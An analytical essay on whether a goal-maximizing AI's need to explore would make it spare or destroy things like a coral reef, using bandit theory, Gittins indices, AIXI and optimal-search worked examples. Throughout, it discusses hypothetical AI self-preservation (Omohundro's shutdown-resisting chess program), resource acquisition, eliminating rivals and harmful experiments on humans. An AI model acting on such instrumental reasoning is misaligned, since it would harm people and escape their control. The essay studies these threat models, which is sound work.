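# Does endless exploration make maximizing agents more or less destructive?

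## The question and the ideas it rests on

A maximizing agent picks the available action with the highest expected value according to its goal. The goal can be anything, such as profit, chess victories or digits of pi. The agent rarely knows beforehand which action serves its goal best, so it has a reason to explore, which means acting to learn something while giving up some of the value the best known action would have yielded. People disagree about how this reason to explore affects everything else in the agent's surroundings.

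The stock example in this literature is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it came upon an untouched coral reef, one prediction is that it would leave the reef intact. The reef holds thousands of species with unusual chemistry, some of which might help it make paperclips, such as a glue that sets under water or a way to make hard material from seawater, and the machine could not study them once the reef is destroyed. The opposite prediction is that it would take the reef apart, because experiments need matter, energy and room, the reef is a convenient source of matter, and dissection may be the quickest way to learn from it.

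Neither prediction assumes that the agent likes reefs. People protect reefs mostly because they like having them around, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, treat the human wish to preserve nature as a "weird contingent drive" in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*. An artificial agent need not share that drive. If the paperclip maker spares the reef, it does so because a living reef helps it make more paperclips.

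### What a trial costs and what it can earn

The alternative to exploration is exploitation, which means using the best option found so far. The textbook example of this choice is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, and learns about an arm's rewards only by trying it.

Suppose a known action produces 10 paperclips a round. An untried action has a 0.2 probability of producing 20 every round and otherwise never produces any, so one trial is enough to find out which. The trial produces 0.2 × 20 = 4 paperclips in expectation, 6 fewer than the known action. If it succeeds, the agent switches and makes 10 more paperclips in every later round; otherwise it returns to the known action and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2 paperclips for each round after the trial. With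 N rounds in all, starting with the trial raises the expected total when 2(N − 1) is greater than 6, that is, when there are more than four rounds.

| Rounds in all | Never try the new action | Try it once, in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 |
| 10 | 100 | 112 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,192 |

The 2 per round is the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. An agent that had to choose before the trial would take the known action and get 10 a round, while an agent that chooses after the trial expects 12. In the ordinary model this value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned, but it can easily be zero. If the untried action could yield at most 9, no finding would change the agent's choice, and the trial would be a waste however many rounds remained.

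A longer future justifies more exploration, including trials with larger initial losses. A trial that lost 600 at first and then gained 2 a round would break even after 300 rounds. An agent that planned millions of years ahead would reject few useful trials because of their initial losses. Exploring early is also worth more, because more rounds remain in which to benefit. In a run of ten rounds, a trial that loses 6 and then gains 2 in each later round brings a net gain of 12 if made in the first round, 2 in the sixth and nothing in the seventh, and a net loss after that.

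People behave roughly this way. In the Horizon Task, used in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a player chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and gets either one choice or six. A player with only one choice has no later choice in which to use what they learn. Volunteers in *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* played a similar game. When they had more choices ahead, they took the best-paying option less often and the novel one more often. They also took the low-paying option more often, which looks more like randomness than calculation, so the human results agree with the arithmetic in direction but not in detail.

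Two assumptions in the example matter a good deal for the reef. The first is that the agent can go back to the known action after a failed trial. If the trial ruined that action, the agent would be giving up 10 paperclips a round for an expected 4, and no future would be long enough to make up for that. A maximizer thus has a reason to be careful with whatever it may want to return to. The second is that the expected loss of 6 counts only paperclips, so it stays the same even if the trial also poisons a lagoon that has no bearing on paperclips.

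The exploration in the example is instrumental, meaning the agent wants it as a means to something else. An instrumental explorer stops once nothing it could learn would be worth what it would give up to learn it. Terminal exploration is exploration that an agent wants for its own sake. If the paperclip maker valued a discovery as much as 7 paperclips, it would try the new action even with one round left, since 4 + 7 is more than 10. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, that chess programs win without anything like a human player's dedication, and they expect a superintelligence to test hypotheses without anything like curiosity. They seem right that an agent can explore a great deal without valuing exploration itself.

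### Three ways to lose a reef

Here, an agent is destructive when it irreversibly removes structures or others' options. An exploring agent can do this through the trial itself, by using up material, or by taking control. These often occur together, but an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others.

The clearest case of damage by a trial comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living human being, because that is the fastest way to test millions of compounds. The harm comes from the experiment itself, not from any need for resources or for the atoms in people's bodies.

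Thorstad doubts that capable systems will hold goals so crudely. He presented the tumour plan to the language model GPT-4o, which refused it on moral grounds. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act. It also bears on whether anyone will build a system with one goal and nothing to weigh against it, while the question here is what such a system, like Russell's, would do.

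A search can also do damage by converting material into the equipment it uses. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions another cancer-curing system, which might kidnap people as test subjects (damage by trial again) or might spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. It also cites Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Examining proofs harms nothing, so the damage in that case would come only from taking material to build the hardware.

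In his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that an agent could also destroy the biosphere without burning it for fuel, since enclosing the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth. In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, guesses that killing all humans would increase the resources an AI could get by only something like a billionth or a trillionth. If he is anywhere near right, the agent gains very little by converting a living planet, and even a weak reason to spare it could be enough. The argument from information is therefore worth testing, because it only has to supply a reason that outweighs this very small gain.

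An agent can take control, and so remove other people's options, without destroying any structure. The paperclip maker could fence off the reef and sink any boat that came near. On a larger scale, Soares argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence might build another, which the first would have reason to prevent. An agent that keeps the reef for study would also have reason to keep fishermen away, since they disturb what it is studying. So even if exploration makes an agent spare reefs, other people may not be free to visit them.

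### Omohundro's four drives

Both predictions about the reef assume that we can know something about how an agent will behave while knowing almost nothing about its goal. Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving AI, set out an early version of this idea in a September 2007 talk. Everything an agent does, including computing and building, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and for almost any goal, more of these is better. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro derives from this four subgoals, which he calls drives, that he expects nearly every rational agent to have.

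The efficiency drive is a tendency to get more out of the same resources, for example by using better algorithms or replacing physical things with virtual ones. The self-preservation drive arises because an agent can't pursue its goal once it stops running. A chess program may therefore resist being shut down, even if its programmer never thought of that possibility. The acquisition drive is a tendency to gather more matter, energy and space. Most of these are beyond Earth, so Omohundro's chess machine starts building a spaceship. The creativity drive is a search for new subgoals that would raise the agent's utility, which amounts to exploration.

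Omohundro fears that an agent driven only by efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition would behave, from a human point of view, like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He says creativity pushes "in a much more human direction than the others", and he thinks it can lead to music, love and poetry. This is among the most hopeful views of exploring machines in the early literature.

The hope is weaker than it sounds. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, lists in its abstract the new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes that creativity leads to. These are all things an agent makes, whereas a reef is something it finds, so an agent could be very inventive in Omohundro's sense while using calcium taken from a reef. Creativity may also directly lead an agent to acquire more resources. According to the LessWrong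 Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a secondary summary of the same work, the creativity drive includes a push for more computing power to search with, and computers take matter and energy. Omohundro left creativity out of a ten-minute version of the argument in March 2008 (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009), though possibly only for lack of time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the general idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that this conflates several claims of very different strength. Even if something would be useful, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help nearly everyone with nearly everything, yet few people rob banks. In *Instrumental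 Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. He says that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

Formal work has not settled whether agents will tend to acquire resources. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires tends to favour choices that leave it more choices later, but he finds no similar tendency to acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove, in a different set-up, that an agent loses nothing by taking resources from a region it is indifferent to if it gains at least as much as it uses in taking them. Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that instrumental convergence is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent can gain near-absolute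 power.

Critics usually raise this objection against the gloomy prediction, but it applies equally to the cheerful one. The fact that a reef's matter would be useful does not show that the agent will come and take it. Nor will the agent necessarily preserve a reef because it holds useful information. Preserving the reef means leaving its matter unused and perhaps guarding the place, so the agent will do it only if what it expects to learn is worth more than the matter and any effort spent on guarding.

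Omohundro does not show which drive takes priority when drives conflict. *The Basic AI Drives* defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open whether one drive can counteract another. In his talk, Omohundro (2007) comes closest to an answer with the Resource Balance Principle. For example, a body has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly bigger heart would help more than slightly bigger lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' room, until a little more of either would help equally. Omohundro applies the principle to organs, program code and memory, but never to the drives themselves.

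Omohundro's remarks on memory still come close to the case of the reef. He says a rational system keeps a memory in full if it may one day save the system's life (his example is an encounter with a tiger), compresses a less important memory, and forgets one that will never help with a decision. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maker would keep the reef whole, keep a record of it and clear the site, or just clear the site. The choice depends on how much it could still learn from the living coral and how many trials or paperclips the same matter and space would yield. Both amounts increase with a longer future, but Omohundro gives no figures for either.

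## When a maximizer stops exploring and when it goes on

Exploration can protect reefs only if it continues, and in the standard mathematics it often stops. A perfectly rational agent may make a few trials, settle on one option and never try another, even if a better one was available.

### Putting a price on an untried arm

In the usual form of the bandit problem, an arm changes only when the agent plays it. A reward counts b times as much as the same reward one round earlier, where the discount factor b is below 1. The discount factor can represent impatience or the probability that there will be another round. If it represents that probability, the agent expects 1/(1 − b) rounds in all, which is 10 at b = 0.9 and 100 at b = 0.99.

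With many arms, there are too many possible plans to compare one by one. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that the agent can instead score each arm separately and always play the one with the highest score. This score, the Gittins index, is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop playing it. The lecture notes *Gittins Index Theorem and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) give an equivalent definition, the highest rent per round an agent would pay to play the arm at least once and then stop at the best time.

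Take an arm that pays 1 in every round with probability q, and otherwise always pays 0. The best plan is to try it once and continue only if it pays. With probability q the agent collects 1 for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − b) and takes up the same amount of discounted time. With probability 1 − q it spends one round and gets nothing. The index is therefore

q/(1 − b) ÷ [q/(1 − b) + (1 − q)] = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − b)).

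For q = 0.1, the index is about 0.53 at b = 0.9 and 0.92 at b = 0.99. The more patient agent would pass up a certain 0.9 a round to try an action with a 90% chance of failing. The same formula applies to the earlier gamble on 20 paperclips a round. The gamble's index exceeds the known action's 10 when b is above 0.75, which means the agent expects more than four rounds. This is the same break-even point as before.

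*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) splits the index into the expected immediate reward and a learning component, which is the value of what the agent could still learn. For the arm with q = 0.1 at b = 0.99, the learning component is about 0.82. It drops to zero after a single trial, because there is nothing left to learn. A high index makes an agent eager to begin exploring but is a poor guide to how long it will continue.

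Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, work through a case in which an agent has to decide when to stop. The agent has opened a box worth 10 and can open two others for 1 each, but may keep the contents of only one box. One closed box holds 14 with probability 1/2 and the other holds 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the one that may hold 14. But that box has an index of 12 and the other has an index of 13, and when the agent can open both, starting with the higher index gives an expected 11.4 rather than 11.3. The agent stops when the best value in hand exceeds every remaining index. If it had already found 14, it would leave the other box shut, even though that box might hold 18.

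### Settling on the worse arm

When rewards are noisy, an agent can also give up on the better arm. Suppose a known arm pays 0.5 a round. An untried arm pays either 1 or 0 each round, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the arm pays 1 in 80% of rounds or in 20%. At b = 0.9, the best plan is to play the untried arm until its failures outnumber its successes by two, and then go back to the known arm. The agent then gets no new evidence about the arm it left, so it never returns. If that arm actually pays 1 in 80% of rounds, the agent still abandons it with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16.

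| Discount factor | The agent quits when failures lead by | Chance of quitting an arm that is in fact better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |

A more patient agent is less likely to abandon a good arm permanently, but it still can at any discount factor below 1. An agent that keeps playing a bad arm will eventually leave it, because it keeps getting evidence that the arm is bad.

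Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who can charge one of a few prices and doesn't know how customers will respond to each. He showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may still never learn which price is best, because finding out for certain would cost more than it is worth. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a more general class of bandit problems.

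A few disappointing samples could lead the paperclip maker to conclude that the reef isn't worth studying, and it would then have no informational reason to preserve the coral. If it destroyed the reef, it couldn't go back and sample it again, as it could with an abandoned arm in the bandit problem.

### An ideal reasoner that stops

These agents can stop exploring even when they consider infinitely many possibilities. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming and 1/4 to the second action giving 1 from the very start. It spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later steps, giving each step less than the one before. The discount factor is 0.9.

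On a scale where 1 in every round is worth 1, never trying the second action is worth 0.5. Trying it once at the start is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns 102/103 to the possibility that the action will never pay. Even if the remaining 1/103 all stood for an immediate and permanent success, another trial would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. That is below 0.5, and waiting longer doesn't raise the bound, so the agent never tries again. If the action begins to pay at step 150, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of time.

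The same thing can happen to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable world, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, but it is about as close as theory comes to a maximizing agent with unlimited computation. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would, on average, end up acting optimally in any computable world. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that it need not. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter say the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way.

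*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof. In one world, an agent gets a reward of 1/2 each round if it stays put, and gets nothing while it walks down a long path to explore. The path gets longer as the agent gets older, so setting out at step t uses up all but a fraction 1/t of the agent's discounted future. A Bayesian agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate in the long run, so if it kept setting out, it would come to expect almost no reward each time. But it has always given the true world some probability w, and nothing it sees counts against that world, so it always expects at least w/2 from its best plan. Once t is large enough, setting out cannot be that plan, so the agent stops exploring. A second world could look identical up to then and later put a permanent reward of 1 at the end of the path, and the agent would never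 discover it. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The theorem shows that AIXI stops exploring in some worlds, but not that it stops in all of them. Whether it stops also depends heavily on the probabilities it starts with. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which departing from a chosen course of action probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as that course yields enough reward, the agent never departs from it. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop, because exploration can be dangerous. They also show that agents built to eventually act optimally in every computable world keep exploring, whereas AIXI has no rule that forces it to.

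### What keeps exploration going

**No discounting.** A separate branch of bandit theory, which *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) traces to a paper by Lai and Robbins, drops the discount factor and measures how much less reward an agent gets than if it had always played the best arm. Lai and Robbins showed that an agent that wants to do well however good the arms turn out to be must try each inferior arm a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each further trial cuts the risk of misjudging an arm by some factor, while the loss from misjudging it rises in proportion to the rounds that remain. The agent therefore never stops exploring, but it explores very little. If the known arm gives a reward half the time and the other arm a fifth of the time, the formula gives about 36 trials of the worse arm in a thousand rounds, 72 in a million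 and 108 in a billion.

The agent in Cohen and colleagues' example would also behave differently without discounting. By step 202, there is a chance of about 1 in 206 that the second action has begun to give a higher reward. A failed trial loses 0.5 in reward, and a success adds 0.5 in every round, so with more than about 205 rounds left the agent does better to try the action than to give it up for good. More generally, Leike reports Hutter's result that Bayesian agents come to act optimally in worlds with finitely many states and no traps (states with no way back), if they look further and further ahead as they age. If they only look a fixed distance ahead, a bad prior can keep them stuck in their current behavior.

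**A changing world.** In a restless bandit, arms change even when nobody plays them, so old findings go out of date. Finding the best plan is intractable in general, but small cases are easy. Suppose a known arm pays 0.5, and a second arm pays either 1 or 0 and switches between the two with probability 0.01 each round. At b = 0.99, an agent that has just seen the second arm pay 0 should try it again fifteen rounds later, and every fifteen rounds after that until it pays 1. The agent should then play that arm until it pays 0, and go back to checking. Its exploration never tapers off, but how often it checks depends on how fast the arm changes. For a very patient agent, the best interval grows roughly with the square root of the average time between switches, so if the arm switched a hundred times less often, the agent would check about ten times less often.

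An agent may stop exploring even though the world might still change. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a change could come at any step, but the agent thinks it less and less likely as time passes, so it stops exploring. The restless agent keeps exploring because it believes a change is as likely tomorrow as it was yesterday.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi studied an intermediate case in 2014, where the total amount of change is limited but can come at any time. If that limit stays fixed as the number of rounds N grows, any agent's worst-case loss grows at least as fast as N to the power 2/3. Their method restarts its learning at intervals, and its number of exploratory trials grows at about the same rate.

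**An agent much smaller than its world.** An agent may also keep exploring because it can't hold everything it needs to know. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't learn one fixed solution that works everywhere, so it does better to keep relearning what suits its present surroundings, which is called continual learning. If it forgets what it knew about an arm, it is in much the same position as if the arm had changed, so an agent that forgot at a steady rate would have reason to explore at a steady rate.

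Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, argue that an agent can't escape this position by getting bigger. They treat the agent as part of the world, like a patch of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that turn black or white by fixed rules, and it can carry out any computation. Any finite patch has finite memory, so there are behaviours it can't produce, however large it is. They then prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

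This result applies only to agents that maximize a quantity called interactivity. In its practical form, interactivity is the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent minus the error of a copy that goes on learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero, more or less by definition. Maximizing it is close to valuing learning for its own sake, which is not a paperclip maker's goal. In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. One kind of network kept its score up by producing a wave of actions that changed just fast enough to need relearning, while another kind collapsed into actions with no predictable pattern. The successful network needed nothing outside itself to learn from, so even an agent that learned forever might have no use for outside things such as a reef.

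**Rivals who adapt.** Lattimore and Hutter describe an extreme case, a world that gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent is about to take. Any agent that follows a fixed computable rule gets no reward there, since the world can run the same rule to predict its action. A real rival could do something similar if it understood the agent well enough. The usual defence is to act partly at random and keep testing options that have given low rewards, because the rival may have changed those rewards. With standard methods for this problem, the number of exploratory rounds grows roughly with the square root of N.

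The differences between these rates become very large over a long future. The figures for rivals and for limited change omit constant factors, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| Situation | How trials grow with N | In a million rounds | In a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms, discounting | They may stop for good | A few | The same few |
| Fixed noisy arms, no discounting | log N | 72 | 108 |
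| Adapting rivals | √N | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Limited total change | N^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Steady change or steady forgetting | A fixed share, here 1 in 15 | 67,000 | 67 million |

All of these figures are for a fixed set of arms. An endless supply of new options would also keep an agent exploring.

### Would a very capable agent keep exploring?

Of these causes, the lack of discounting seems the most likely to last, because it is part of the goal. The paperclip maker has no obvious reason to prefer a paperclip today to one in a million years. But a steady risk of being destroyed works like a discount factor. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each round plans as if b were 0.999, so it may settle on the worse arm like any other agent that discounts. It would have to become very safe before it could explore like an agent that doesn't discount.

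Change matters less to a capable agent, because it can learn how things change. Tides alter a reef twice a day, but an agent can predict them without new experiments. It needs new trials only when a change affects its goal and it can neither predict the change nor observe it without experimenting. The laws of chemistry stay the same, and reef creatures evolve new compounds slowly, so an agent would have reason to check for them only occasionally.

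A capable agent will still be smaller than the world that contains it, as Lewandowski and colleagues say. Whether that keeps it exploring depends on how much of the world it needs to know about. Perhaps everything relevant to paperclips fits into a modest theory of materials and machines. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that learned models converge on the underlying function that generates reality. If that is right, a good enough model could replace most trials. I expect it is closer to the truth for steel wire than for ecosystems or other minds, but no result here settles the matter.

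Of the causes of continued exploration, rivals are the most likely to disappear, since a sufficiently powerful agent may be able to get rid of them. That would be destructive in itself. It would also save the agent from having to keep checking what its rivals have changed, a benefit in addition to the one Soares describes.

The restless bandit shows how much an agent might give up for this kind of predictability. In a round when the second arm yields 1, the agent expects a discounted total of about 81 from then on. If it could lock the arm in that state, it would get 100, so it should be willing to give up as much as 19 to do so. The known arm takes 38 rounds to yield that much. If the paperclip maker harvested a glue from the reef, and the supply varied with storms, grazing fish and visiting boats, the paperclip maker would have a similar reason to wall off the lagoon, remove the fish and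 keep the boats away.

However, locking can prevent improvements as well as losses. In the example, the agent loses nothing by preventing further change, because 1 is the highest reward the arm can ever give. But if the reef might one day produce something better than any known glue, freezing it would remove that chance. An agent would have most reason to lock down the things it already relies on and less reason to interfere with things that may still surprise it. Often it could put sensors in the lagoon and forecast the supply, which would cost far less than a wall and leave the fish alone.

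An agent can't eliminate its own smallness in this way, though it can reduce it by building more memory and computers, which takes matter. Removing its rivals and stabilising its supplies wouldn't necessarily end its exploration either. If it didn't discount the future, it would keep testing noisy options at Lai and Robbins's rate. For the worse arm in their case above, that is about 36 more trials each time its future becomes a thousand times longer.

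## How much of its resources an explorer spends on trials

In the bandit models, a trial is one round of play. When a machine builds things, a trial also uses matter that could have gone into finished products, and a machine with more matter can run more trials.

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximizer would divide its resources between looking for better methods and making paperclips. Early on it would put a lot into the search, because an improvement would apply to everything it made afterwards. As the search turned up less and less, it would shift its resources to production and use the best known method "over and over and over again". He was answering the hope that any rational agent must explore, and so must sometimes get bored. In his view, boredom evolved in people because it made them explore, and people, unlike a paperclip maximizer, now value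 novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a larger version in 2025, in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible but can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to make cheesecakes and try them. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them on trials over its first million years, never making the same cheesecake twice. Once further gains became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found. They think this would be the best strategy for a system that cared only about cheesecake, though they don't expect a real system to be like that.

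Suppose an agent can turn a billion galaxies into cheesecake. Using one galaxy for trials is worthwhile if they improve the recipe by more than about one part in a billion, because the improvement across the remaining galaxies then outweighs the loss of the first. The agent destroys everything in that galaxy by exploring, and everything in the other 999,999,999 by exploiting what it learned. An agent that never explored would also destroy all billion galaxies, but would make a worse cheesecake.

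### Dividing the stock

The best size for the search depends on how much designs differ. Suppose an agent has a stock of M units. Each trial costs one unit and reveals the quality of one random design. After n trials, the agent uses the other M − n units to produce the best design it has found. It therefore chooses n to maximize

(M − n) × (expected quality of the best of n designs).

If a design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n designs has an expected quality of n/(n + 1). An agent with M units then maximizes its expected total quality by making √(M + 1) − 1 trials, or roughly √M. With 100 units, it should make 9 trials and then 91 products with an expected quality of 0.9 each, for an expected total of 81.9.

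If quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0, the expected best of n designs is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. One more trial then adds about (M − n)/(n√(2 ln n)) to the value of production and costs √(2 ln n), the value of one product. These are equal when

M = n(1 + 2 ln n).

Under the approximation, the agent spends about 4.5% of its stock on trials when M is a million and 2% when M is a trillion. A more careful calculation gives 5% and 2.2%.

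Extraordinary designs are more common under a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a design's quality exceeds x is x^(−a) for any x above 1. The smaller a, the tail index, is, the more common they are. For a above 1, *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) proves that the expected quality of the best of n designs grows as n^(1/a). The agent should then make M/(1 + a) trials, which is a third of its stock at a = 2 and a quarter at a = 3. At a = 1 or below, even a single random design has infinite expected quality, so expected values can't be used to compare different numbers of trials.

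| How quality varies | Trials with a million units | Trials with a trillion units |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 million (0.0001%) |
| Bell curve, mean 0 | 45,000 (4.5%) | 21 billion (2%) |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 333,000 (33%) | 333 billion (33%) |

The bell-curve figures depend on the mean of 0, which makes a typical design worthless. If designs averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 1, an agent with a million units would spend only about 0.25% of them on trials, because even a bad design would be nearly as good as the best.

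The same formulas apply to the cheesecake story. Suppose the billion galaxies held enough matter for 10^50 one-kilogram cheesecakes. With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, the trials would use less than twice the mass of the Earth. With the bell curve they would use between four and five million galaxies, and with the Pareto distribution about 333 million. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess of a single galaxy falls between the first two results.

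In all three cases the number of trials grows with the stock, even where the share spent on trials falls. Exploration therefore gives the agent no reason to want less. It makes extra stock more valuable, because the agent can use a larger stock to find a better design as well as to make more copies. An agent with one fixed design doubles its output when its stock doubles. For an exploring agent, going from 100 units to 200 multiplies the total value by 2.12 if quality is evenly spread, and doubling a large stock multiplies the total value by 2.83 if quality follows the Pareto distribution at a = 2. In the Pareto case, the agent should even accept a bet that doubles its stock with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise leaves it with nothing, whereas an agent with a fixed design should refuse. Thorstad and Gallow would point out that getting more stock may still take more than it is worth, but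 exploring makes the agent willing to give up more for it.

The calculation also uses all the matter, with n units going into trials and M − n into products. It treats all units as interchangeable, so a tonne of living coral is worth the same as a tonne of gravel. To spare the reef, the agent would need a reason beyond a general need to explore for thinking the coral more useful intact than as a trial or a product.

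### When to stop

An agent that fixes the number of trials in advance will waste some of them if it finds an excellent design early. It does better to decide after each trial whether to make another. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem, of which the boxes that might hold 14 or 18 were an example. The index of each box is what Weitzman calls its reservation price z, the sure reward that would make the agent indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If there is no delay, z satisfies

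opening cost = expected amount by which the reward exceeds z,

where a reward below z counts as exceeding it by 0. Weitzman calls the searcher Pandora. Pandora's rule is to open boxes in order of reservation price, and to stop when the best reward in hand exceeds all the prices that remain.

Weitzman's example is a research department that can develop two technologies but will use only one of them. Alpha costs 15, takes one year and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. The department should still start with omega, because its reservation price is 58.0, against 55.8 for alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 overall, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the department can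 skip alpha.

Reservation prices depend only on the rewards above z, so how far a failure falls below z doesn't matter. Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs are good candidates for early trials. A trial's rank also doesn't change if it poisons a lagoon the agent doesn't need. Danger to the agent's own search does count, and Weitzman notes that his formula can include the chance of an accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. The paperclip maker therefore has a reason to avoid experiments that might blow up its own factory, but no similar reason to avoid ones that endanger other people's factories.

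For an agent that will mass-produce the winning design, the prize is an improvement multiplied by everything it has yet to make. George Stigler used the same product for shoppers in *The Economics of Information* (1961), where the expected saving from one more search is roughly the quantity the buyer wants times the expected fall in price. The agent should make another trial as long as

stock left × expected improvement > value of the stock the trial uses up.

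An explorer deciding whether to make another trial needs to look only one trial ahead. Its stock of resources only shrinks and its best known design never gets worse, so a trial that isn't worth making now won't be worth making later.

Suppose design quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best design so far scores 0.99, and a million units of resources remain. The next trial has a 1 in 100 chance of beating 0.99, by 0.005 on average, so the expected improvement is 0.00005. Over a million units, that improvement is worth 50, while the trial uses resources worth about 1, so the agent should continue. Once the best design scores 0.999, the next trial is worth only 0.5, so the agent should stop. With a trillion units left, that same trial would be worth 500,000.

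In the 1970s, the physicist Richard Feynman worked out exact thresholds for a similar problem, in which a diner chooses at each meal between a familiar dish and a new one. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered his notes and proved his solution optimal in *Resolving Feynman’s restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*. With n meals left and quality evenly spread from 0 to 1, the diner should keep trying new dishes until one scores above √n/(√n + 1), which is 0.91 with 100 meals left and 0.5 at the last meal. For Pareto quality with a = 2, they found a threshold of √n + 1, which falls from 11 to 2 over the same period. The 2,520 people they tested also became less choosy as their meals ran out, and did almost as well as the optimal rule.

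In the Pareto case, the length of the search depends largely on luck. Under the √n + 1 rule, an agent with a large stock uses about 40% of it on trials on average. It has a 50% chance of stopping before it has used 41%, and a little over a 20% chance of using more than 60%.

### Endless arms and single prizes

So far, one trial has been enough to show exactly how good a design is. In *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms*, Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997) studied a noisier problem, in which each play of an arm either succeeds or fails. There are infinitely many arms, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They proved that over a long run of n plays, the expected number of failures is at least about √(2n) for any strategy. Their proof divides a stock in much the same way, by imagining an agent that tries some number of arms once each and then knows which is best without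 further trials.

They also found strategies with at most about 2√n failures in n plays. One of these plays each arm until it fails, then moves on to a new one. If an arm succeeds √n times in a row, the strategy stays with that arm. If it tries √n arms without such a run, it stays with the one that has the best record. In a million plays, this strategy should fail no more than about 2,000 times. An agent that always abandons an arm at its first failure should fail about 72,000 times.

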